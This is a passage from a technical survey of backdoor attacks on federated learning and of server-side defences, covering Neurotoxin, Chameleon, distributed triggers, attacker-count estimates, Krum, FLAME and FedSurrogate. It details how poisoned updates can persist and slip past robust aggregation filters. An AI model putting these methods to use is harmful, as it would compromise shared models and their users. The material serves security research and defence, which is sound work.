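where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If $v$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight, the average increase in loss is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin's backdoor had a smaller trace than the ordinary one, so random changes should damage it less. Honest updates aren't random, however, so this is only indirect evidence about persistence.

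Even the longest of these lifespans is short compared with a full training run. The experiment with 100 clients per round ran for about 3,000 rounds, and the backdoor stayed above 50% for 154 of them after the attacker left. An attacker who wants the backdoor to work when the model is released would have to keep poisoning until shortly before then, or return later.

### Images that resemble the target class

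Dai and Li's Chameleon attack builds on their findings about interferers and facilitators. It is designed to make the model's features for triggered images less like those of the original class and more like those of the target class. If cars in front of striped walls have features close to those of birds, honest training on cars should damage the backdoor less, and honest training on birds should help maintain it.

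The malicious client mixes poisoned and ordinary images and trains in two stages. In the first, it trains every layer except the final classifier with supervised contrastive learning. In its standard form, the loss for an image $i$ in a batch is

$$-\frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{s\in S(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_s/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\tau$ is a temperature and $S(i)$ contains the other images with the same label. The poisoned images carry the label "bird", so the loss draws them towards real birds and pushes them away from cars. In the second stage, the client freezes these layers and trains the classifier on the same data.

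A malicious client also needs to train on ordinary images for its backdoor to last. In an experiment with seven poisoned images and batches of 64, Dai and Li found that raising the poisoned share of each batch shortened the backdoor's life and lowered its average success. A client that trains only on poisoned images doesn't teach the model to distinguish them from ordinary cars, so honest clients' later training on cars quickly erases the backdoor.

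Dai and Li assume that the attacker fully controls one client in each of a series of rounds and that the server clips updates. The attacker needs images of both the original and the target class, but doesn't need to see other clients' data. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of handwritten characters, Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of the earlier attacks used for comparison. They also remained durable in deeper networks, where the earlier backdoors faded quickly.

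### Changing the trigger or choosing the layers

The attacks described so far keep the trigger fixed and change how the client trains. *A3FL* (2023) also changes the trigger. Some earlier attacks optimised a trigger on the malicious client's own model, but averaging and later training produce a different global model, on which the trigger works less well. In A3FL, the attacker keeps adjusting the trigger to allow for these changes, aiming to make it work for longer after the attack stops.

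*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes A3FL as an attack that requires control only of the client's data. Attacks with an optimised trigger also need the test that Wang and Zhao applied to distillation attacks, which here means trying the final trigger on a global model trained without any malicious clients. If the trigger fools that model too, some of its apparent persistence comes from a universal adversarial perturbation, which honest training doesn't particularly tend to remove.

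*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2024) describes an attack that concentrates on the layers that matter most for the backdoor. An attacker can look for these layers by training a clean and a backdoored copy of the model, swapping one layer at a time between them, and measuring how attack success changes. The attacker then keeps the other layers close to the values that honest training would produce.

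Changing only a few layers can make an update much smaller. If 18 layers would each have changed by the same amount, changing only two of them reduces the update to $\sqrt{2/18}$, or a third, of its original size. This doesn't obviously make the backdoor last longer. Neurotoxin chooses weights that honest clients seldom change, whereas the layers most important to a backdoor may also be important to the main task.

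### Triggers suited to the model or the scene

In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that some model designs preserve certain trigger patterns better than others. They use fractal patterns, which repeat at several scales. Networks with shortcuts between layers give these patterns several routes to the output.

To predict whether a pattern $\delta$ suits a model, they measure how strongly each layer's output $f^{(l)}$ responds to it and add the responses with weights $\alpha_l$:

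$$\mathrm{SRS}(\delta)=\sum_l\alpha_l\left\|\frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}\right\|_2,\qquad \mathrm{SCC}=\frac{\mathrm{SRS}(\delta_{\text{fractal}})}{\mathrm{SRS}(\delta_{\text{static}})}.$$

An SCC above 1 means the model responds more strongly to the fractal pattern than to a conventional trigger. The study reports a strong correlation between SCC and attack success. It recommends attacking through clients with responsive model designs, but ordinary federated averaging requires every client to use the same design. The score therefore seems more useful for choosing a trigger than for choosing clients. The study also claims that suitable designs retain the pattern, but Lian and colleagues found no results reported for the period after poisoning stopped.

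*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses triggers that look natural in the scene. In its attack, SABLE, the trigger for a hair-colour classifier is a pair of sunglasses. For traffic signs, it is a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign. The malicious clients use an image-editing model to add these objects to their own photographs, and the researchers discard edits with obvious flaws. A person can later activate the sunglasses backdoor by wearing a pair in front of the camera.

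The malicious clients train on clean and edited versions of the same pictures. Their loss rewards correct answers on clean images, the target answer on edited ones, and a clear difference between the features of the two versions. It also penalises distance from the current global model. As in Neurotoxin, the clients reduce changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. Herath and colleagues report high attack success with little loss of clean accuracy when 10% to 20% of clients are malicious, both under plain averaging and under four ways of combining updates that are more robust.

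High attack success against these defences doesn't show that a backdoor will last. Sunglasses are common, so honest clients may have correctly labelled photographs of people wearing them. By Dai and Li's account, such photographs should erase the backdoor faster. Ordinary users could also activate it by accident. A rare object would reduce both problems but give the attacker fewer chances to use the backdoor.

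### Theoretical claims about existence and detection

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues also try to prove that backdoors are hard to rule out. Their main theorem states that, under certain conditions, a model with adversarial examples (inputs it misclassifies after a small perturbation) can also have a backdoor. The attacker changes the weights so that the unperturbed input has the effect the perturbed one had before.

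Consider one layer with weight matrix $W$. Let $h(x)$ be the input to this layer when the model receives $x$, and let $e_j$ be the change in $h(x_j)$ caused by the perturbation of edge-case input $x_j$. The attacker needs a weight change $\Delta$ such that

$$\Delta h(x_i)=0\ \text{for ordinary inputs},\qquad \Delta h(x_j)=We_j\ \text{for edge-case inputs}.$$

Put all the vectors $h(x)$ into the rows of a matrix $A$, and put the vectors $e_j$ into the columns of $E$, with zeros for ordinary inputs. The conditions become $\Delta A^{\top}=WE$. If $AA^{\top}$ is invertible, one solution is

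$$\Delta=WE(AA^{\top})^{-1}A,\qquad \|\Delta\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt N}{s},$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the perturbations, $N$ is the number of edge-case inputs and $s$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. The bound assumes a fully connected network with standard ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and weight matrices of norm at most 1.

The invertibility condition is hard to meet because it requires the layer to receive at least as many values as there are examples in the ordinary and edge-case sets combined. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues attacked receives only 512 values, so it doesn't meet the condition for the full training set of 50,000 images.

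When the condition holds, an attacker can create a backdoor without adversarial examples by making the layer respond to the edge-case input as it does to an ordinary image of the target class. Adversarial examples are useful because they may allow a smaller change to the weights, but the bound can still be large if $s$ is small.

Wang and colleagues also show that this construction requires a large change when an edge-case input produces nearly the same values as an ordinary one, which supports choosing unusual inputs. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for a fixed set of examples. It doesn't show that a client can reach those weights through averaged and clipped updates, that the backdoor would work on new triggered inputs, or that it would survive honest training.

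Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor, which they define as any input on which the model $f$ differs from a correct function $g$, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions. For any such list, they construct a network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when no values satisfy it. An efficient method for detecting backdoors could therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

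This result covers only the hardest cases and an exact check of every possible input. Its definition counts any ordinary mistake as a backdoor. A defender who looks for a small trigger that changes many answers has an easier task, and Neural Cleanse succeeds against many simple triggers. The result also does not cover a server that inspects the updates as well as the finished model.

They also claim that a backdoor can occupy a region so tiny that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it, but the proof in their preprint contains a mistake. It uses inputs with $n$ independent values, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and places the backdoor where their average is at least 1/2. By symmetry, half of all inputs satisfy that condition, so the region isn't tiny.

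Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. By a standard inequality, the region's probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$. Both functions are zero outside the region, so a search that starts there gets no information from the gradient. The repaired result still applies only to a specially constructed pair of functions and evenly spread inputs. A defender who has real images could start the search from them, or from unusual inputs like those an attacker would choose.

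## How many clients the attacker needs

A backdoor built from small updates works only if the server keeps selecting the attacker's clients. Researchers often guarantee this in their experiments, for example by placing one malicious client in every attacked round. A real cross-device system picks clients at random, so an attacker's chances depend on how many clients it controls.

### The odds of being selected

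Suppose an attacker controls a share $p$ of a large population, and the server picks $m$ clients at random in each round. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $m$ is 100, then $0.999^{100}$ is about 0.905, so about 9.5% of rounds include an attacker. The table gives the results for other values of $p$, also with 100 clients per round.

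| Share of clients the attacker controls | Rounds that include an attacker | Average wait, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

Model replacement requires the server to select one of the attacker's clients only once, so an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients can wait to be selected. The server has a 99% chance of selecting at least one of those clients within 50 rounds.

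Random selection is a bigger problem for an attack that has to build up over several rounds. If honest training removes 5% of the backdoor's remaining change each round, about 58% is left after an average wait of 10.5 rounds. About one wait in 20 lasts more than 30 rounds, by which time less than 22% is left.

A limit on update size makes this worse. With a limit of $\rho$, each malicious client can move the global model by at most $\rho/m$, and a round includes $mp$ malicious clients on average. Together they move the model by up to $p\rho$ per round. If honest clients remove a fraction $r$ of the accumulated change each round, the average change levels off at

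$$\frac{p\rho}{r}.$$

The number of clients per round doesn't affect how many clients the attacker needs, because a larger round includes attackers more often but dilutes each of them more. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that this number didn't affect robustness, though they studied attacks on general accuracy rather than backdoors.

In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to raise a parameter by 0.30 under a size limit of 0.10. If the attacker controls 0.1% of clients and fading is 5%, the change levels off at 0.002. Even with 1% fading, the attacker would need to control 3% of clients to reach 0.30.

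### One piece of the trigger per attacker

An attacker with several clients can give them all the same trigger or split one trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second approach, called the distributed backdoor attack.

1. The attacker designs a trigger, such as four short bars near the corner of an image, and assigns one bar to each of four malicious clients.
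2. Each client adds its own bar to some of its images, gives them the target label and trains on them along with ordinary images.
3. The clients send their updates, and the server averages them with the honest ones.
4. The attacker activates the backdoor with all four bars together, a pattern that no client has trained on.

Xie and colleagues compared the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) with a single attacker who trained on the whole trigger. In a test where every attacker took part in every round, DBA had the higher attack success rate on all four datasets, which covered loan records, handwritten digits and two collections of photographs.

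In another test, each attacker sent a single update scaled up by a factor of 100. On handwritten digits, the four DBA attackers sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the attack success rate was 89% for DBA and 21% for the lone attacker. DBA also evaded two aggregation rules meant to resist malicious clients. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect.

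"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" compares an attack that splits the trigger among several clients with one that gives the whole trigger to a single client. The total number of altered pixels was kept almost equal in the two attacks, but the distributed attack still sent four malicious updates for every one from the single attacker. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of having more attackers.

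### Adding attackers or splitting the trigger?

None of the 19 studies in the review by Lian and colleagues compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers. Lian and colleagues made this comparison themselves in 875 training runs, 20 of which did not finish. Each run had 100 clients, with ten selected per round. They kept the clients, the clients' data and the order of selection the same within each comparison.

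In the main test, the server selected clients at random for 200 rounds. Four attackers would send about 80 updates in that time, and one attacker about 20. The attackers then left, and training continued with only honest clients for another 100 rounds. The table gives attack success rates in percent when the attackers left and 100 rounds later, averaged over five runs.

| Images and network | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one piece each | Four attackers, two pieces each |
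|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 86.7 → 81.6 | 99.3 → 97.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Digits, convolutional | 41.5 → 18.4 | 92.0 → 67.3 | 36.0 → 29.0 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
| Clothing, fully connected | 63.9 → 62.3 | 97.8 → 96.1 | 99.4 → 98.2 | 99.9 → 99.7 |
| Clothing, convolutional | 29.9 → 19.0 | 94.4 → 79.3 | 40.6 → 25.3 | 94.3 → 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 → 17.2 | 87.0 → 53.2 | 86.4 → 43.6 | 88.4 → 56.6 |
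| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 → 23.7 | 81.1 → 60.8 | 75.4 → 44.3 | 82.4 → 58.8 |

Adding attackers who used the whole trigger raised attack success in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. The smallest gain was on digits, in a test where the lone attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time. The largest gain came with 14 attackers, while four attackers added at most 64.6 points.

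Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had effects ranging from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5. This range covers only cases in which both versions had the same opportunity to tune their training, so it excludes the convolutional networks in the table, where splitting lost up to 56.1 points. Lian and colleagues had set the malicious clients' training to two passes over their data because that was enough for the whole trigger, but single pieces often needed more. With six passes, splitting gained 0.8 to 8.7 points on these networks.

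On CIFAR-10, giving each attacker two neighbouring pieces of the trigger produced a backdoor that lasted about as well as one trained on the whole trigger, with only half as many trigger pixels in each poisoned image.

Lian and colleagues also approximated the DBA test with scaled updates, using CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack retained 8.5 points more success than a lone attacker who had sent one update, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than the lone attacker, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The number of malicious updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients that send them. Under random selection, controlling more clients is the main way to send more updates, but a hospital that takes part in every round can send many on its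 own.

### Where the pieces go, and what each one does

In the original attack, the bars are only a few pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, splitting often became an advantage. The table shows how many percentage points splitting added to attack success after 100 honest rounds.

| Images and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
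| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Digits, convolutional | −38.3 | −35.1 |
| Clothing, convolutional | −54.0 | −48.4 |

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, moving the bars to the corners raised the split attack's success by 28.5 points and the whole trigger's by only 2.3. The last two rows come from clients that made only two passes over their data, so they don't show whether corner placement would help with enough training. The reason for the improvement is also unknown, because the move put the bars both further apart and nearer the edges of the image.

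The split attack also teaches the model to respond to single pieces of the trigger. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective piece alone achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on separate pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time, and no model needed all four.

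Wehbi and colleagues describe an attack that works only when several triggers appear together. They consider it especially stealthy because each trigger has no effect alone. Splitting a trigger among clients doesn't seem to produce such a backdoor. To create one, an attacker would probably have to train on examples with a single piece of the trigger and the correct label, as well as examples with the whole trigger and the target label.

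When Lian and colleagues repaired models with Neural Cleanse, it suppressed the response to pieces of the trigger as well as to the whole, although removing the response to the whole might have left a working piece behind. The repair was less effective against bars in the corners, where the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time and the whole trigger 35.4%. Splitting did not generally help malicious updates pass three filters, though these differed from the two rules in the DBA paper.

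These results apply to small image patches and federated averaging, with four pieces and either four or 14 attackers. Nobody has made the same comparison with words, semantic triggers or triggers that the attacker keeps optimising. Lian and colleagues ran each setting only five times. If splitting had no effect, all five differences would still have the same sign in one case out of 16. The researchers added the layout tests after seeing the main results, and treat them as exploratory.

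### Published attacks under random selection

In some studies of federated backdoors, the server picks a client controlled by the attacker only once. In others, it picks one at fixed intervals or in every round of the attack. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of clients, which attacked whenever the server happened to pick them during a 300-round period.

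The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, with ten per round, and the handwriting test had 3,550, with 30 per round. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 attacked rounds and the number of honest rounds for which the rate then stayed above 50%. The researchers followed each model for 300 honest rounds.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, success (%) | CIFAR-10, lifespan | Handwriting, success (%) | Handwriting, lifespan |
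|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| DBA | 37.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

DBA did worse than a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels, contrary to the original claim. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of the DBA and edge-case backdoors never rose much above 50%, so their lifespans of zero don't show that they faded quickly.

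Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness to the attackers no longer taking part together. Experiments by Lian and colleagues partly support this. On clothing images with a convolutional network, the attack lost 20.5 points from splitting when all four attackers joined every round and 53.8 points under random selection, although the expected number of malicious updates was the same. But on digits the losses were nearly equal, at 53.6 and 56.1 points, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 splitting made almost no difference either way by the end of the attack. Too little local training may explain DBA's failure on handwriting at least as well.

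IBA's high scores also call for caution, because the attack relies partly on a universal adversarial perturbation. It trains a separate network to generate triggers, and these fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 images before the attacker had sent any updates.

Dao and colleagues also found that extra attackers don't always reinforce one another. Two methods for making backdoors last, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, were less effective when the malicious clients had different data than when they shared the same data. For example, Neurotoxin clients with different data may avoid different weights, so their combined changes overlap more with the weights that honest clients use.

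### How many clients could an attacker control?

BackFed assumes the attacker controls 10% of clients, which is demanding for a large system. In its word-prediction test on Reddit posts, 10% is about 8,300 people. Some recent work assumes an even larger share, such as one experiment by Wehbi and colleagues in which ten of 30 clients are poisoned.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems that run on phones. They consider it plausible for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients if the attacker can only poison data, and 0.01% if the attacker can write the updates. In earlier papers on attacks that lower accuracy, researchers assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of clients, often with only 50 to 100 clients in the system.

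Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument mainly on cost. To write updates directly, an attacker has to take over the phone's software. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, rent access to phones that someone else has already compromised, or break into a popular app. Buying enough phones to control 0.01% of a billion would take 100,000 devices and cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and keep adapting to changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who could do all this might earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

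In experiments with plain averaging, attackers who controlled 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4% by manipulating updates, while data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced it only to 81.4%. With more robust ways of combining updates, even attackers with 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The limits on how many phones an attacker can control should apply to backdoors too, but the conclusion that federated learning is robust may not, because a backdoor can succeed without any loss of general accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight clients, exactly 0.01% of the total, for model replacement in their word predictor, so the server would pick one of them only about once per 100 rounds. Poisoning data alone took at least 0.5% of clients, which is more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. In a large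 system, the limits on attacker-controlled phones are therefore a strong argument that data poisoning would fail, but ruling out model replacement also requires a limit on update size.

The number of clients the attacker needs also depends on how the server weights clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data-poisoning client up to 100 times the average amount of data. If the server weights clients by their data, an attacker with 0.1% of clients could have about 9% of the total weight. The server can prevent this by capping how much data it counts for each client, or by giving every client equal weight, as Dao and colleagues do.

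Fake clients could be much cheaper than phones, since one computer might pose as thousands of devices if the server doesn't check them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator prevents this, and say that an operator who can't should fix its device checks before using federated learning. That is reasonable advice, but their figures apply only to operators who can block fake clients. Cost is also less of a barrier in small systems. In an app with 10,000 users, 0.1% is ten phones, which would cost about $250.

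An attacker could also compromise software that many phones share, such as a popular app or a code library used in many apps. A single break-in might then give the attacker far more than 0.1% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that this would still require unpatched security holes in the phones, and that someone inside the company that makes the app could probably also take over the server, which would make malicious clients unnecessary. Their point about more profitable crimes is less convincing for an attacker who wants the backdoor itself, such as a government trying to influence a widely used model.

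In a federation of ten hospitals or banks, a single compromised member makes up 10% of the clients and can take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective at lowering accuracy in such systems. They also cite contracts and professional maintenance as reasons for confidence. These make a break-in less likely, but they don't reduce the share of clients an attacker controls after breaking in. A member may not need to be malicious, since Wehbi and colleagues note that clients with too little data may train on outside data that an attacker has poisoned.

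## Defences that inspect client updates

A server that receives each update separately can compare the updates before averaging them and reject or shrink the suspicious ones. These comparisons matter most in small federations and are impossible under secure aggregation.

### Krum and trimmed mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client who knows the other updates can make any weighted average equal a vector of its choice, using essentially the same calculation as exact model replacement. They therefore looked for a rule that selects one update instead of averaging them all.

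Two malicious clients can defeat a server that selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update, which moves the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends an update equal to that average, where the total squared distance is smallest. Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule avoids this by ignoring distant updates.

1. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, where $n$ must be greater than $2f+2$.
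2. For each update $u_i$, it finds the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, $N(i)$.
3. It adds up the squared distances to them, which gives the score $s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\|u_i-u_j\|^2$.
4. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards the rest.

Suppose five clients train a model with two weights. The main task uses the first weight and the backdoor uses the second, which the attacker wants to raise by 0.30. A scaled attack must send 1.50 for that weight, because averaging divides it by five. The attacker could instead send a small update close to the honest ones. With $f=1$, each update's score covers the two updates nearest to it.

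| Client | First weight | Second weight | Score, scaled attack | Score, small attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| Attacker | 0.25 | 1.50 or 0.05 | 4.215 | 0.010 |

Krum rejects the attacker's scaled update and selects client B's. If the attacker submits the small update instead, Krum selects it because it has the lowest score. The attacker must know roughly where the honest updates lie, which it can estimate by training a clean model on its own data.

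To compute a trimmed mean, the server takes each weight separately, discards the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the clients' values, and averages the rest (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*). With five clients and $\beta=20\%$, it discards one value at each end. The table compares how far each rule moves the second weight.

| Attacker's value | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean |
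|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

Both rules remove most or all of the scaled attack's effect, but they let the small attack move the weight further than plain averaging does. Krum applies the selected update at full size instead of one-fifth size, and the trimmed mean divides by three instead of five. If honest training reversed none of this movement, the small attack would need six rounds to bring the weight to 0.30 under Krum and 30 rounds under plain averaging.

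Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates. It reduced the success rate of model replacement from 65.2% to 2.9%. But it raised the success rate of constrain-and-scale, which makes malicious updates look normal, from 13.9% under plain averaging to 26.8% (the paper's text gives 46.8%). On handwritten digits, however, Multi-Krum reduced the success rate of constrain-and-scale from 53.2% to 14.2%.

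Krum's mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out such backdoors. It says that the selected update points, on average, in roughly the direction that improves the main task, which a backdoored update can also do. The guarantee also requires honest updates to agree closely. If $g$ is their expected value and $\sigma_u$ is their typical distance from it, the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sigma_u<\|g\|,$$

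where $\eta$ depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers. For ten clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.8, so honest updates may typically differ from $g$ by at most a fifth of its length. Late in training, $g$ shrinks towards zero while random differences between clients remain, so the condition eventually fails. This is also when model replacement works best.

Yin and colleagues proved that some influence is unavoidable. If a share $\alpha$ of $m$ clients is malicious and each client has $n$ examples, then for a standard class of learning problems no rule can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

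$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

If the malicious share stays the same, adding clients reduces only the second term. The attackers' contribution depends on their share and on how much data each client has, because clients with little data produce noisier updates, which make malicious ones harder to detect.

### FoolsGold, FLAME and BackdoorIndicator

Several malicious clients working towards the same backdoor may send unusually similar updates. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in 2018, reduces the weight of such clients. In simplified form, client $i$ receives the weight

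$$1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(h_i,h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the sum of the client's updates so far. Two clients with a cosine similarity of 0.95 would each receive a weight of 0.05, while a client whose nearest match is 0.20 would receive 0.80. The rule doesn't limit the number of attackers, but a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. Honest clients with similar data can also look like accomplices.

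FLAME, introduced by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues in 2022, combines three measures.

1. The server measures the angles between clients' models and uses a clustering algorithm to find a group that contains more than half of them. It rejects the clients outside this group.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median update size.
3. It averages them and adds random noise to the result.

Clustering should remove clearly different updates, while clipping and noise weaken any backdoor that gets through. Clipping and noise can also support a formal guarantee without inspecting individual updates.

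BackdoorIndicator, which Li and Dai introduced in 2024, tests returned models on a task the server planted. It relies on the observation that training a new backdoor helps preserve an earlier one with the same target label.

1. Before a round, the server briefly trains the global model to give chosen labels to images unlike the normal training data.
2. It sends this model to the clients, which don't know about the planted images.
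3. Honest training tends to erase the planted task, whereas training a backdoor towards the same label tends to preserve it.
4. The server tests each returned model on the planted images and rejects any model that still remembers them too well.

The server doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But an honest client with very little data may hardly change the model, so it could also preserve the planted task and fail the test.

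### Honest clients with unusual data

Filters based on distance or direction are less reliable when client data is non-IID. Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. both assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. As *Cronus* (2019) explains, Krum relies on honest updates lying close together. If one client types in Welsh and the others in English, the Welsh client's honest update may be further from the rest than a careful attacker's. In that case, the filter can't exclude the attacker without also excluding the Welsh client.

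Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *FedSurrogate* for their own defence and seven others. The table gives results in percent for four defences on CIFAR-10, where four of 20 clients trained on the same whole trigger. The "success with even data" column is for clients whose data have the same distribution, and the other columns are for non-IID data.

| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, non-IID | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Clean accuracy |
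|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.3 | 99.8 | – | – | 90.3 |
| FoolsGold | 0.3 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 42.1 | 87.3 |
| FLAME | 0.8 | 1.9 | 99.8 | 31.9 | 83.2 |
| AlignIns | 0.2 | 87.8 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 87.8 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.3 | 1.6 | 99.8 | 9.1 | 87.9 |

AlignIns, which checks the directions and signs of updates, and FoolsGold both work almost perfectly when data is evenly distributed across clients, but fail when it is non-IID. Tests with evenly distributed data are therefore weak evidence of how these defences would perform in a real federation. FLAME still stops the backdoor with non-IID data, but it rejects about five of the 16 honest clients and lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points.

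FLAME wrongly flagged between 31.4% and 32.0% of honest clients (its false-positive rate) for every dataset and attack. This consistency suggests that FLAME's settings were the main cause. If FLAME kept the smallest possible majority, 11 of the 20 clients, and all 11 were honest, it would reject five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.3%. The rate might be quite different in a larger federation.

A filter can also flag honest clients instead of attackers. FedGrad, which examines gradients in the final layer, caught only 1% of Neurotoxin attackers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but flagged 98% to 100% of honest clients. The attack then succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell to 44.6%, compared with 70.0% under plain averaging.

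### FedSurrogate and FAROS

FedSurrogate tries to rescue honest clients that a clustering algorithm has wrongly flagged. It also keeps part of the information in rejected updates.

1. The server finds the five layers in which clients' updates disagree most about direction.
2. It clusters the clients using only those layers and provisionally trusts a group containing more than half of them.
3. It scores every client on how its weights differ from the average in the direction of the average update, and combines this score with those from earlier rounds.
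4. It uses the scores to remove outliers from the trusted group and to rescue some clients from outside it.
5. For each client that it still considers malicious, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client. The resulting update counts at 30% of the normal weight.

Abacha and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, four of the 20 clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their own images. All clients took part in all 100 rounds. The attacks were a whole trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin.

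FedSurrogate kept attack success below 2.1% in every case, with false-positive rates between 1.1% and 9.1%. FLAME was the only other defence that stopped the backdoor in every test, but its false-positive rates were 31% to 32%. FedSurrogate's average clean accuracy was 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 66.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.3% and 56.8% for FLAME. Increasing the number of clients to 100, with the same share of attackers, did not noticeably weaken FedSurrogate.

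Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged 1.0% of honest clients and caught 99.8% of attackers, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% and caught 98.8%. These results, reported by Abacha and colleagues, contradict their claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-positive rate for every dataset and attack. FedSurrogate's large advantage over FLAME doesn't depend on that claim.

The experiments may also have made attackers easier to find. Malicious clients made five passes over their data per round and honest clients made two, so part of the difference that FedSurrogate detected may have come from longer training. The paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. It states that honest clients score high and attackers low, but the algorithm removes high scorers from the trusted group and rescues low scorers.

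FAROS, the defence by Hu and colleagues, makes small differences between updates easier to see. After normalising the updates, the server raises each coordinate $g$ to a power while preserving its sign:

$$g\rightarrow \mathrm{sgn}(g)\,|g|^{\varphi},\qquad \varphi=1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)e^{-\kappa D}.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the updates vary in direction, and $\varphi_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ are fixed settings. If one coordinate is four times as large as another, raising both to the power of 2 makes it 16 times as large. The server uses a high power when the updates look alike and a lower one when they vary widely, because a hidden attack may be hard to see among similar updates. It then averages the few updates that are most similar to all the others, and accepts a fixed number of clients whose updates are closest to that average.

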